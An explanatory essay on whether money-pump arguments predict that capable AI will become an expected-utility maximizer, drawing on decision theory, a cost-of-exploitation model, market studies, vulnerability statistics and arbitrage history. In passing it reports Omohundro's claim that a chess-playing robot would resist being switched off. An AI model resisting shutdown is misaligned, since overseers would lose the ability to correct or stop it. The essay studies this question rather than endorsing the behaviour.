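# Do money-pump arguments push AI toward expected-utility maximization when exploitation is costly?

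## What a money pump is and how it became a forecast about AI

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent who makes it, that leaves the agent with a sure loss. An agent here is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Decision theorists have used money pumps since the 1950s to argue that preferences should be consistent in certain ways, because otherwise a trader who understands them could take the agent's money and give nothing in return.

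In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the money-pump idea to predict how advanced AI systems would behave. A system that wasted money or time in circular trades would do worse at whatever it was built to do. On this reasoning, capable systems will end up without such flaws and so will act as if they maximize expected utility. If that is right, people can predict something about future machines without knowing how they will work inside. But someone has to run the pump, which takes money, information and a willingness to bear some risk. How much of the prediction holds given these requirements is an open question.

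### Preferences and expected utility

An agent prefers A to B, in the sense that matters here, if it would choose A when it could have either. It is indifferent if A and B are exactly level for it, so that a penny added to one of them would decide the matter. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Utility is a number that stands for how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

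EU(L) = p₁ · u(o₁) + p₂ · u(o₂) + …

Here o₁ is an outcome, p₁ its probability and u(o₁) its utility.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) starts with the same calculation in money. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3 on average. Utility replaces pounds because people want things other than money, and because a second million usually changes a life less than the first. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0 to nothing, 10 to $1 million and 11 to $5 million. It will choose a sure million over a 90% chance of five million, because 10 is more than 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The choice looks timid in dollars, but it maximizes the agent's expected utility.

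Not every set of preferences fits such a formula. Those that do satisfy four conditions, the axioms of expected-utility theory:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who can't rank a career in law against a career as a clarinettist, and still can't when the law firm adds $1,000 to the salary, violates it. (Had the two been exactly level, the $1,000 would have settled it.)
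- Transitivity: an agent that likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options leaves their order alone. If you prefer a trip to Paris to a trip to Rome, you also prefer a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of Paris to one with a 10% chance of Rome.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when the chance of C is high enough. Someone who prefers $20 to $10, and $10 to a broken leg, will accept some risk of the broken leg for the extra $10, though perhaps only one in a billion.

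Preferences that satisfy all four are coherent. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the original result linking coherence to utility. Mathematicians now have a family of these results, called representation theorems. Each shows that an agent with coherent preferences chooses as if it had a utility function and always took the option with the highest expected utility. The agent need not actually store utilities or calculate expected utility.

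A theorem of this kind links preferences that obey the axioms to choices that fit the expected-utility formula. It doesn't show that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms will lose anything as a result. Someone who doesn't find the axioms compelling can therefore accept the theorem without changing their preferences. Showing that they should change them takes a separate argument, and money pumps are the usual candidate.

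### One round of the pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 50 cents to swap what it has for something it prefers. The agent starts with A, and a trader offers it C in exchange for A and 50 cents. It accepts because it prefers C to A. For the same reason, it then pays 50 cents to swap C for B, and another 50 cents to swap B for A. The agent now has A again but is $1.50 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle.

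A fairly sensible rule of thumb can produce such a cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the fullest recent defence of these arguments, gives the example of a corrupt dean, tracing it to a 1955 article by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. A new hire can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. The hire chooses prestige when the pay gap is small and money when it is large, and so prefers full to associate professor, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean leads the hire around this cycle, charging $20 a step. Majority voting can also give a group cyclic preferences, even when each member's preferences are orderly.

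The size of the payment is arbitrary. Gustafsson assumes only that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up something, perhaps very little, to get it. On this argument, an agent that will pay a tenth of a cent per swap is as irrational as one that will pay $20, though the difference matters a lot to a trader deciding whether to run the pump.

A Dutch book is the equivalent of a money pump for beliefs. It is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells it both, the agent pays $1.20 and collects $1, losing 20 cents whether or not it rains. If instead the agent would sell each ticket for 45 cents, the bookmaker can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1, so the agent loses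 10 cents. Only prices that sum to $1 prevent both kinds of loss, which is one reason for wanting the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to one.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for Arbital, a site that explained mathematics and AI safety, goes through this argument and then concedes that nobody sensible trades that way. A dealer who buys and sells at a single price will lose to anyone who knows more about the weather. Real dealers buy at a lower price than they sell, and a small inconsistency within that gap need not cost them anything.

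### An agent that sees the trades coming

Gustafsson points out that the three-swap pump works only on an agent that treats every offer as if it were the last. An agent can lose money to someone who knows what is coming when it doesn't, without having irrational preferences, so a fair test tells the agent the whole sequence in advance. The agent can then reason backward from the last offer, where it would pay to swap B for A. If it accepts the second offer, it will therefore end up with A and $1.50 less, whereas if it refuses, it will keep C and have paid only 50 cents. It prefers C to A, so it refuses, and the pump stops after the agent has made one swap, for something it prefers to what it had.

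*Money-Pump Arguments* responds with a different order of offers, the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with A. The trader first offers to let it keep A and end the trading for 50 cents. If the agent refuses, the trader offers to swap A for B for free and then end the trading. If it refuses that too, the trader offers to swap A for C, also for free.

We can work backward from the last offer, where the agent would take C because it prefers C to A. At the middle offer, it is therefore choosing between B now and C later, and it prefers B. That means that at the first offer it is choosing between A with 50 cents less and B. It prefers A even at that price, so it pays, in effect to protect itself from its own later choices. It could have kept both A and the 50 cents by refusing all three offers.

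In an earlier repair, the trader repeats an offer that the agent turns down. That version requires the agent to keep expecting that it will choose rationally, even at points it could have reached only by choosing irrationally, which is a strong assumption. The upfront version doesn't need this assumption, because every choice that backward reasoning recommends also ends the game. A longer chain of the same kind can take more than $1 million from the agent, provided a small bonus wouldn't change any of its preferences.

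The agent might object that having A minus 50 cents when it could have kept A is a different outcome from simply having A minus 50 cents, and a worse one. Gustafsson replies that if any such distinction counts, no sequence of choices could ever break a rule, because the outcomes could always be described in a way that makes the choices comply. He allows two outcomes to differ only where a rational agent may care about the difference. That seems fair in an argument about what is rational, but less clearly so in a forecast of what a machine will do, since a machine might care about the difference anyway.

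Independence gets a pump too, and Arbital has a simple one. It relies on a pair of choices that many people make. They take a sure $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is just the first with everything cut in half, so by independence the answers should match. (With the utilities given earlier, 5 beats 4.95 as surely as 10 beats 9.9.)

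To take money from the agent, the trader sets a switch to "sure million" and offers a coin flip that pays nothing on heads and whatever the switch is set to on tails. Before the flip, the agent has a 50% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to turn the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the agent can now get a sure million, so it pays another penny to turn the switch back.

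An agent with foresight wouldn't pay the first penny, because it would know it was going to undo the change. Charging up front exploits this agent too. Suppose the switch starts on the $5 million gamble, and the agent can turn it to the sure million for free if the coin lands tails. Before the flip, the agent doesn't want to make that change but foresees that it will, so it will pay a penny to have the switch locked. It could have had the same gamble for free by leaving the switch alone.

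For continuity, Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Suppose someone prefers $20 to $10 and $10 to a broken leg, but won't accept any risk of a broken leg for the extra $10. They hold a lottery ticket that pays $20 except for a one-in-a-million chance of a broken leg. They prefer a sure $10 to that lottery, and a sure $19.99 to the $10, so they will pay a penny to remove the risk. They would pay the same penny, or even several dollars, if the risk were one in a trillion. Bales, who presents the argument in this form, calls it quasi-exploitability. The penny removes a real if tiny danger, so the person suffers no sure loss, though they may look foolish.

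Gustafsson finds the money-pump arguments for three of the four axioms compelling. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes both, and the one for continuity assumes all the rest. The argument for completeness assumes none of the other axioms, but other philosophers dispute its bearing on AI, and if it fails, the arguments that assume completeness need new support. The argument against a simple three-way cycle of preferences would be unaffected, because it does not assume completeness.

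### From a test of rationality to a prediction

Gustafsson asks what a rational agent would prefer, whereas Omohundro had been asking what a machine would turn into. Axioms alone wouldn't tell him because, as Omohundro (2007) points out in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, it is hard to argue that an AI which came about in some complicated way will obey a particular list of rules. He thought it was a stronger argument that an AI would lose something by disobeying them. He therefore restated the theory in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. His example is someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley, and who spends the day driving between them. The driver wastes petrol even though no trader takes any money.

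Omohundro (2008) concludes in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He argues that much else follows from this step, including the now familiar claim that a chess-playing robot will resist being switched off unless its designers are very careful.

His argument relies on two forces, the first of which is pressure from other agents. In a talk from the same year, published as a transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he explained that adversaries have an incentive to find your irrationalities and take money from you. Markets push people toward consistency in this way, and competition between species does something similar in evolution. But he added that both can only act on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. In the 2007 talk, he had illustrated this with a bird that attacked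 its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers, so evolution had not removed the flaw.

The other force is the system itself. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own code could look for every vulnerability, including those that nobody has yet used against it, and repair them all. Omohundro wrote that the machine has an incentive to do this "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", a condition that later retellings tend to drop.

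Yudkowsky's version is more guarded about how far the process goes. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* turns the driving example into taxi rides at $50 each, so that one circuit of the Bay Area costs $150, and asks who would put up with that. The system might notice the waste and change, or its programmers might notice it. Training that rewards good results would also tend to remove the habit, even if no one thought of it as irrational. Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect coherence, because it takes far too much computation. He predicts that people won't be able to name in advance any large inconsistency in a highly optimized system, since any inconsistency easy enough for people to spot would be easy enough for the system to remove. He also allows that some inconsistencies may do the agent no damage, in which case they aren't worth even a tiny amount of computing power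 to fix.

Bales stated this loose family of arguments as premises. The first, Exploitability, is that a money-pump argument supports each axiom, so an agent that violates any of them would accept some series of trades ending in a guaranteed loss. The second, Avoidance, is that artificial general intelligence (for Bales, AI roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive work) will not be exploitable in this way. Together with a representation theorem, these two premises imply that such systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility. The third premise, Informativeness, is that knowing this would help people make useful predictions about the systems' behavior.

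Bales rejects all three. Exploitability fails at continuity, for the reason already given. He argues against Avoidance that full immunity to money pumps is probably not worth what it takes to achieve, and against Informativeness that any behaviour fits some utility function. He also warns that philosophers' results about rationality may rest on assumptions that are true of rational agents but false of machines. For instance, Gustafsson argues that a rational agent can't escape a pump just by making a plan and sticking to it, but a program that does stick to its plan will still keep its money. Bales thinks the existing results probably do carry over to machines, except for continuity.

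Avoidance is the premise most directly affected by the costs of exploitation. An agent is exploitable if some series of trades would pump it, and exploited only if someone carries out those trades. Gustafsson's proofs are all about exploitability. His standard is that an agent would pay for something it could have kept for free "in some possible situation", which is enough for a theory of rationality. But pressure on an actual AI system has to come from actual losses, or from somebody (perhaps the system itself) who expects losses and thinks they are worth preventing.

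Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this objection early, in *AI prediction case study 5*, a commentary on Omohundro's paper. They observed that humans are not expected-utility maximizers and do fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but don't generally lose money to the same blatant trick repeatedly. An AI that limited its losses about as well as people do would face only weak pressure to become fully consistent. They granted that an expected-utility maximizer would find even those small losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't yet one has no reason to agree. They expected the case for growing consistency to be strongest in highly competitive settings, where others are likely to exploit any weakness they can.

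For example, the trader with the 50-cent swaps earns $1.50 from one round. If it takes $2 worth of effort to learn that the agent's preferences are circular, and the agent stops trading after that round, the trader is better off leaving it alone. The agent then loses no money and has its circular preferences intact.

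## What exploitation costs, and how much inconsistency that leaves alone

Spending $2 to find a cycle that yields $1.50 loses money if the cycle is used only once. The search can be profitable if the agent stays for several rounds, or if the agent is software and there are many others like it, perhaps a thousand. A small model, devised for this report with made-up dollar figures, shows how these factors combine.

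Suppose an agent has a three-way cycle in its preferences and will pay up to e for each swap. An exploiter spends F to find the cycle, then c per swap on fees, computing and acquiring the item the agent wants next. After each full round of three swaps, the agent quits with probability q, perhaps because it has noticed the loss or run out of money. The exploiter can do the same to n identical copies of the agent.

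An agent that quits with probability q after each round completes 1/q rounds on average. Each round has three swaps, each swap earns the exploiter e − c, and the exploiter pays for the search only once. So:

Expected profit = 3n(e − c)/q − F

The exploiter makes money only if e is greater than c + qF/(3n), the exploitation threshold. If e is at or below this threshold, pumping the agent isn't profitable, so the inconsistency remains.

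If c = $0.10, q = 0.25 and F = $20, the threshold for a single agent is 0.10 + 0.25 × 20/3, or about $1.77. F includes the cost of failed searches, so if testing an agent costs $1 and one agent in 20 has a usable cycle, finding each cycle costs $20 on average. The agent that pays 50 cents a swap would stay for four rounds on average, which is twelve swaps at a profit of 40 cents each. The total of $4.80 is less than the $20 search cost, so nobody has a reason to exploit this agent, even though it is exploitable.

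The result depends heavily on how quickly the agent notices it is being exploited. An agent that always quits after one round is safe up to $6.77 a swap, but one that stays for a hundred rounds on average is safe only up to about 17 cents a swap.

Foresight also makes an agent much less profitable to exploit, at least in the short version of Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump. An agent that reasons backward from the last offer won't go round the cycle, but it will pay once to end the trading. With one payment per agent, the threshold becomes c + F/n, which is $20.10 for a single agent.

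### One search, many copies

Companies can run thousands of copies of the same AI model, and an exploiter who finds a cycle in one copy can use it on all of them. The threshold falls quickly as the number of copies grows:

| Copies | Threshold if the agent treats every offer as the last | Threshold if the agent foresees the offers and pays once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.77 | $20.10 |
| 10 | $0.27 | $2.10 |
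| 100 | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $0.12 |

Five copies are enough to make the 50-cent agent worth pumping, since they bring in $24. But adding copies can never lower the threshold below c, because the exploiter pays c on every swap.

Copying also helps the developer, who can repair every copy at once. If the developer fixes the problem after the exploiter has pumped four copies, the exploiter has made $19.20, which is 80 cents less than the search cost. Copying also gives the developer more reason to act. At 50 cents a swap, one copy loses $6 on average and a thousand copies lose $6,000, so a $3,000 repair is worthwhile for a thousand copies but not for one. Whether a widely copied system loses much therefore depends on how soon its developer notices the problem.

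The threshold applies to each cycle separately, so an agent could have hundreds of small cycles and lose nothing, unless a single search found many of them together. Exploiters also give an agent no reason to fix inconsistencies below the threshold. They might teach it to stop paying $5 a swap, but not to stop paying $1. The result can be an agent without large, easily found inconsistencies, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted. That may be enough for some forecasts, but a representation theorem requires preferences that satisfy the axioms exactly. The model also makes exploitation look more attractive than it is, because it treats the profit as safe, while real traders need capital and can lose it.

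### Whether a repair is worth it

Even an agent that others could pump at a profit may do better to stay as it is. Bales argues that the benefits of immunity are smaller than they look, because an exploiter has to know about the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to do so. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, for instance, only someone who has the mineral can run the pump.

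Coherent preferences also fail to protect an agent from most of the ways people actually take advantage of each other. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the other side, and some employers rely on their workers having nowhere else to go. An adversary who can't run a money pump can try one of these instead.

Making an AI's preferences coherent takes effort that could instead go into teaching it about financial markets, which might protect it better from exploitation. Calculating expected utility over finely described states of the world is also computationally intractable. A system can describe the world more coarsely or approximate the calculation, but it then loses some detail or accuracy.

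The least obvious drawback of consistency that Bales describes arises when an AI trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it has to drop one of these preferences. If it reverses the last one, the successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI considers a worse outcome. This assumes that the AI cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about. Human developers who retrain a model don't face this problem, because they don't share the model's cyclic preferences.

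In the model above, these costs let some inconsistencies persist even above the exploitation threshold. A single agent that pays $3 a swap loses $36 on average, and the exploiter makes a profit of $14.80. If fixing the inconsistency costs $50, the agent is better off taking the loss.

Bales offers company boards as evidence that organizations can succeed despite being exploitable. A three-member board that decides by majority vote has cyclic preferences if Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Democracies can also have cyclic preferences over time, if one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Both face strong competition yet keep voting. Bales infers that being exploitable does them little harm, or that voting brings benefits that make up for it.

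He calls this handwaving, and it is fairly weak evidence. A board that could have a cycle may seldom have one. Outsiders also usually can't choose which questions the board votes on or in what order, which supports the idea that exploitation is costly. But three directors who disagree have to settle things somehow and may have no better method than voting, while a developer who wants a more consistent AI model has more options.

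Greater intelligence might make the axioms harder to satisfy. Bales cites the observation that many animals come closer to satisfying them than people do. An agent that notices finer differences between outcomes has more preferences to keep consistent, and so more ways to violate the axioms.

He still accepts the weaker forecast that pressure will push AI systems *toward* immunity to exploitation, mainly in situations they are likely to meet, and most of all where the risk is serious.

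### When exploiters compete with each other

The model has one exploiter. If there are several, they compete for the same victim, which can protect it. David Laibson gives an example in his lecture slides, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018). Someone who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life values an apple at $10 million. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But if they believe that only one farm's apples will work, that farm can charge them a fortune.

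Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that no consumer in a competitive equilibrium makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. Such a series is called a Dutch book, here made up of trades rather than bets. In a competitive equilibrium, supply matches demand and all buyers and sellers make the choices they think best at the going prices. The result holds even if consumers have false beliefs about their own future behavior and their preferences change from day to day. But their preferences must be time-separable, meaning that the value of what they consume on one day doesn't depend on what they consume on another.

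Laibson works through a case with a consumer who cares too much about the present. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts she consumes on three days, she ranks her options by these formulas:

Day 1: ln x₁ + ½(ln x₂ + ln x₃)

Day 2: ln x₂ + ½ ln x₃

On day 1 she gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, and she wrongly expects to keep doing so. On day 2 she gives day 3 only half as much weight as day 2. She starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3.

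| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the day-1 trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the day-2 trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A trader with no competitors can offer her a bundle that is smaller in total but more even across days 2 and 3. By her day-1 formula it is exactly as good as what she has, so she accepts. On day 2 her priorities have changed, and the trader sells her back the uneven split, again on the worst terms she will accept. She ends up with less on every day than she had at the start, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit. When traders compete, she exchanges half a unit for half a unit on day 1 and reverses the exchange on day 2, so she ends up with what she had at the start.

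An earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004), found that losing Dutch books are impossible without transaction costs, except in special cases. Transaction costs make them plausible, but only for agents that misjudge their own future behavior. If every trade in the example carried a small fee, the consumer would pay two fees and end up where she started. She would have skipped both trades if she had foreseen her change of mind.

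The theorem doesn't cover an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same moment. Laibson and Yariv's consumers have orderly preferences at any given time and are inconsistent only across time. But the reasoning partly carries over. If rival traders all know about the cycle, they will undercut each other until the price of a swap falls to c. The agent still wastes 3c per round, but no trader earns back the cost of finding the cycle, so traders have little reason to look for one when rivals can easily copy the discovery.

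This complicates the claim that markets push people toward consistency. Competition among exploiters weakens that pressure, because it removes the losses an agent would have learned from. An agent learns much more from a single trader when it has no one else to trade with. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the pressure to be strongest in highly competitive settings, which may be true where inconsistent agents compete with consistent ones and the losers drop out.

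The protection also covers only Dutch books. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and trades in a competitive market until she has 3, 2 and 1. She still has 6 units in total, so nobody has pumped her, but by her preferences on each of the three days, she was better off before trading. Longer contracts can reduce this sort of harm. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) found that the welfare loss from such present-biased preferences vanishes as the contract gets longer.

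Hidden charges can survive competition too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank account costs $100 a year to run and half the customers fail to foresee $40 of fees. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, where the bank breaks even. Customers who miss the fees pay $120, while those who foresee them pay $80 and go to, say, $10 worth of trouble to avoid them. A rival could offer an account with no hidden fees for $100 and explain the first bank's fees to everyone, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because customers who understand the fees do better by staying and avoiding them.

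In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) showed that a market can itself exploit people who judge a lottery by looking at one previous buyer and buy if that person did well. A $2 ticket with a 10% chance of paying $10 is worth only $1 on average, but one in ten of these people will come across a winner and want a ticket. The market can exploit them through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value, so traders can gain from it only at other traders' expense.

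The two results are compatible because they involve different mistakes. Laibson and Yariv's consumers can mispredict what they will do tomorrow, while Rubinstein and Spiegler's buyers are wrong about what they are buying. The buyers' mistake is poor inference rather than inconsistent preferences, and a lucky buyer can come out ahead, so this is not strictly a money pump, despite the paper's title. But it supports Bales's point that people mostly lose money in ways other than money pumps.

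### If AI makes exploitation cheap

One could reply that these costs won't last. AI could search for inconsistencies and carry out the trades for almost nothing, and Bales himself mentions that an adversary with access to an AI's source code might exploit it more easily. If F and c both fell to a hundredth of their values in the example, the threshold for one agent would fall from $1.77 to less than 2 cents.

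Software security gives some idea of what happens when AI makes weaknesses much easier to find. A flaw in a program is a bit like an inconsistent preference, because it may do no harm until someone exploits it, and security firms count both the flaws and the attacks. By November 13, 2026, the firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, while another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that cataloguers have also been adding old records, which accounts for some of the rise.

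Attackers did not keep up with all this. The share of flaws exploited stayed near 1.4% during 2026, compared with 1.9% for the first half of 2025 in VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). This share is the number of flaws newly seen under attack divided by the number newly published in the same period, so some of the attacked flaws are older. Because many more flaws were published, the number exploited still rose. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025 and 1,363 in 2026 by mid-November, a rise of 54% with six weeks left in the year.

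Making flaws easier to find doesn't seem to have made the average flaw more attractive to attackers. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help and could confirm attacks on only 14, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. However, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Garrity also warns that attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the recent figures may grow, and they may already be growing. He counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, which, if the counts are comparable, leaves 868 for the next four and a half months.

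Attackers can be selective even when they move fast. In November, over 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for keeping medical records, became public. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that after VulnCheck put vulnerable copies of the program online as bait, the first attacks came within a day. Over 23 days there were more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. They used just eight flaws, two of which had been public since earlier in the year. An attacker who already has a way in gains little from another one, and these attackers reused a few flaws many times and left the rest alone, as the model would suggest. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, likewise found that attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws that can do a lot of damage.

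So the reply is partly right. Cheaper exploitation means more exploitation, and an AI developer would be unwise to count on today's costs. But attackers still leave most software flaws unused. Software is an imperfect comparison, though. One flaw can expose a whole hospital's records, while a money pump may bring in a few cents at a time, so attackers have more reason to exploit software. But a published flaw often comes with a fix, which makes it less useful to attackers and may partly explain why they exploit such a low share.

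That matters for the forecast about AI, because Omohundro expected capable systems to repair their weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Software maintainers routinely do this, but they prioritize the most dangerous flaws. Cornelißen describes a June 2026 directive that tells US federal agencies to set repair deadlines according to whether attackers can reach a flaw from the internet, whether they are already exploiting it, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases the agencies have three days. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now accept private reports only for serious flaws. They handle low- and medium-severity flaws, which made up over 90% of the reports they received, in public, where more people can help.

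## Royal Dutch and Shell, 3Com and Palm: mispricings that everyone could see

In the example of the agent with circular preferences, finding the cycle was the exploiter's biggest expense. Finding a mispricing in financial markets can cost almost nothing, because prices are public and banks and funds already employ thousands of people to compare them. Yet the shares of Royal Dutch and Shell were mispriced relative to each other for decades, and those of 3Com and Palm for about two months. If search were the only obstacle, such obvious mispricings of large companies should have disappeared within days.

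Traders profit from inconsistent prices through arbitrage, which means buying the cheap side and selling the expensive one. In textbooks this takes no capital and carries no risk. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses a simple example to explain why real arbitrage usually requires capital and involves risk. Suppose a contract for German government bonds costs DM240,000 in London and an identical one costs DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and leaves deposits totaling DM6,500 with the two exchanges. If both prices then move to DM242,500, the trader collects DM2,500 from each exchange and gets the deposits back.

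But the Frankfurt price might rise to DM250,000 first, and the trader would then immediately owe the exchange another DM5,000. The contracts will be worth the same on the delivery date, so a trader who has the money can wait, but one who doesn't must close the position at a loss despite being right about the prices.

### One oil business, two share prices

In 1907 the Dutch company Royal Dutch and the British firm Shell combined their businesses but kept separate shares. Royal Dutch received 60% of the cash flows and Shell 40%, so Royal Dutch's total market value should have been 1.5 times Shell's. Anyone could check this using the share prices printed in newspapers.

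It usually wasn't, according to de Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*. From 1980 to 2002, the price of Royal Dutch relative to Shell was off by an average of about 10% in one direction or the other. At the extremes, Royal Dutch was about 30% too cheap and 22% too expensive. (De Jong and colleagues give these as logarithmic gaps of −36% and +20%.)

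Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, found a pattern in the gap. Each share tended to follow the stock market where it traded most. A good week in London would therefore tend to lift Shell relative to Royal Dutch, although both had claims on the same oil. They tested several explanations, including voting rights, currency movements and the timing of dividends. Only differences in investors' taxes could explain any of the pattern, and they couldn't explain all of it.

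A trader bets on such a gap closing by buying the underpriced share and selling the overpriced one short. Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it, and later buying one to give back. This was fairly easy with Royal Dutch and Shell, because both were huge companies whose shares traded heavily. But nobody could exchange one share for the other, and the gap did not have to close by any particular date.

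De Jong and colleagues simulated arbitrage in twelve pairs of companies with this structure. After trading costs, it earned up to almost 10% a year more than its exposure to the overall market would justify. But returns typically varied by more than 30 percentage points from year to year, and some positions would have taken almost nine years to pay off.

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), whose partners included two Nobel prize-winning economists, made this bet in 1997. Royal Dutch was then 8–10% too expensive, and the fund put $2.3 billion into the trade, half on each side. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and LTCM lost heavily on many other positions. It had to close the Royal Dutch and Shell trade when the gap had grown to about 22%. Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund puts its losses on pairs of shares at $286 million, more than half of that from this pair.

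The companies ended the gap by merging fully, which eliminated the separate shares. They announced the merger on October 28, 2004, and the old shares last traded separately on July 20, 2005. De Jong and colleagues found that in six other pairs that merged this way, prices moved sharply toward the correct ratio around the announcement. With a merger coming, arbitrageurs no longer had to worry about waiting years for the prices to converge.

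### Why arbitrageurs can be weakest when they are most needed

LTCM's loss is an example of noise-trader risk, the risk that a mispricing will grow before it shrinks, forcing the arbitrageur out at a loss. The term comes from a 1990 paper by Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann. Noise traders trade for reasons unrelated to what an asset is worth, such as a mood or a rumor.

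In their model, two assets pay the same dividends forever, but noise traders' opinion of one of them keeps changing. Arbitrageurs have to sell after one period, and by then the noise traders' opinion may be even further from the truth. This risk makes arbitrageurs cautious, so the two prices can stay apart even though everyone knows the dividends are the same. The noise traders may even earn more on average than the arbitrageurs, because they hold more of the asset that their own changing opinion makes risky. This weakens the idea that markets reliably take money from people who make mistakes.

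Shleifer and Vishny add that arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money. Their investors can't easily judge a complicated trade, so they judge the arbitrageur by recent results. If a gap widens, the investors see a loss and may withdraw money just when the trade has become more attractive. This can be reasonable, since a loss could also mean that the arbitrageur is bad at the job.

The model has three dates. An asset is worth V, and everyone will know this at date 3. Until then, noise traders are too pessimistic, by S₁ at date 1 and S₂ at date 2. Arbitrageurs know the true value and have funds of F₁ at date 1, of which they invest D₁. At date 2, if the price is still too low, they invest everything they have, F₂. There is one unit of the asset, so its price is the total amount that noise traders and arbitrageurs spend on it:

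p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

The arbitrageurs' funds at date 2 depend on how well they have done:

F₂ = a(D₁ · p₂/p₁ + F₁ − D₁) + (1 − a)F₁

The first bracket is what the arbitrageurs have left after the price change, including any cash they held back. The number a measures how strongly investors react to results. If a = 1, the arbitrageurs keep what they have left. If a = 1.2, investors withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost.

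In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, here in millions of dollars, the asset is worth $100 million, a is 1.2 and the arbitrageurs start with $20 million, all of which they invest. The noise traders are too pessimistic by $30 million at date 1 and by $40 million at date 2. The price at date 2 depends on the arbitrageurs' funds, which in turn depend on the price, so we have to solve the last two equations together:

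| | Date 1 | Date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise traders spend | $70.0m | $60.0m |
| Arbitrageurs spend | $20.0m | $16.4m |
| Price | $90.0m | $76.4m |
| Gap between price and value | $10.0m | $23.6m |
| Return from buying now and waiting for date 3 | 11% | 31% |
| Arbitrageurs' share of the asset | 22.2% | 21.4% |

The arbitrageurs are selling even though the gap has more than doubled and the return from betting against it has almost tripled. They lost about $3 million when the price fell, and their investors withdrew another $600,000. Each extra dollar of pessimism would now lower the price by about $1.36, because it would also shrink the arbitrageurs' funds.

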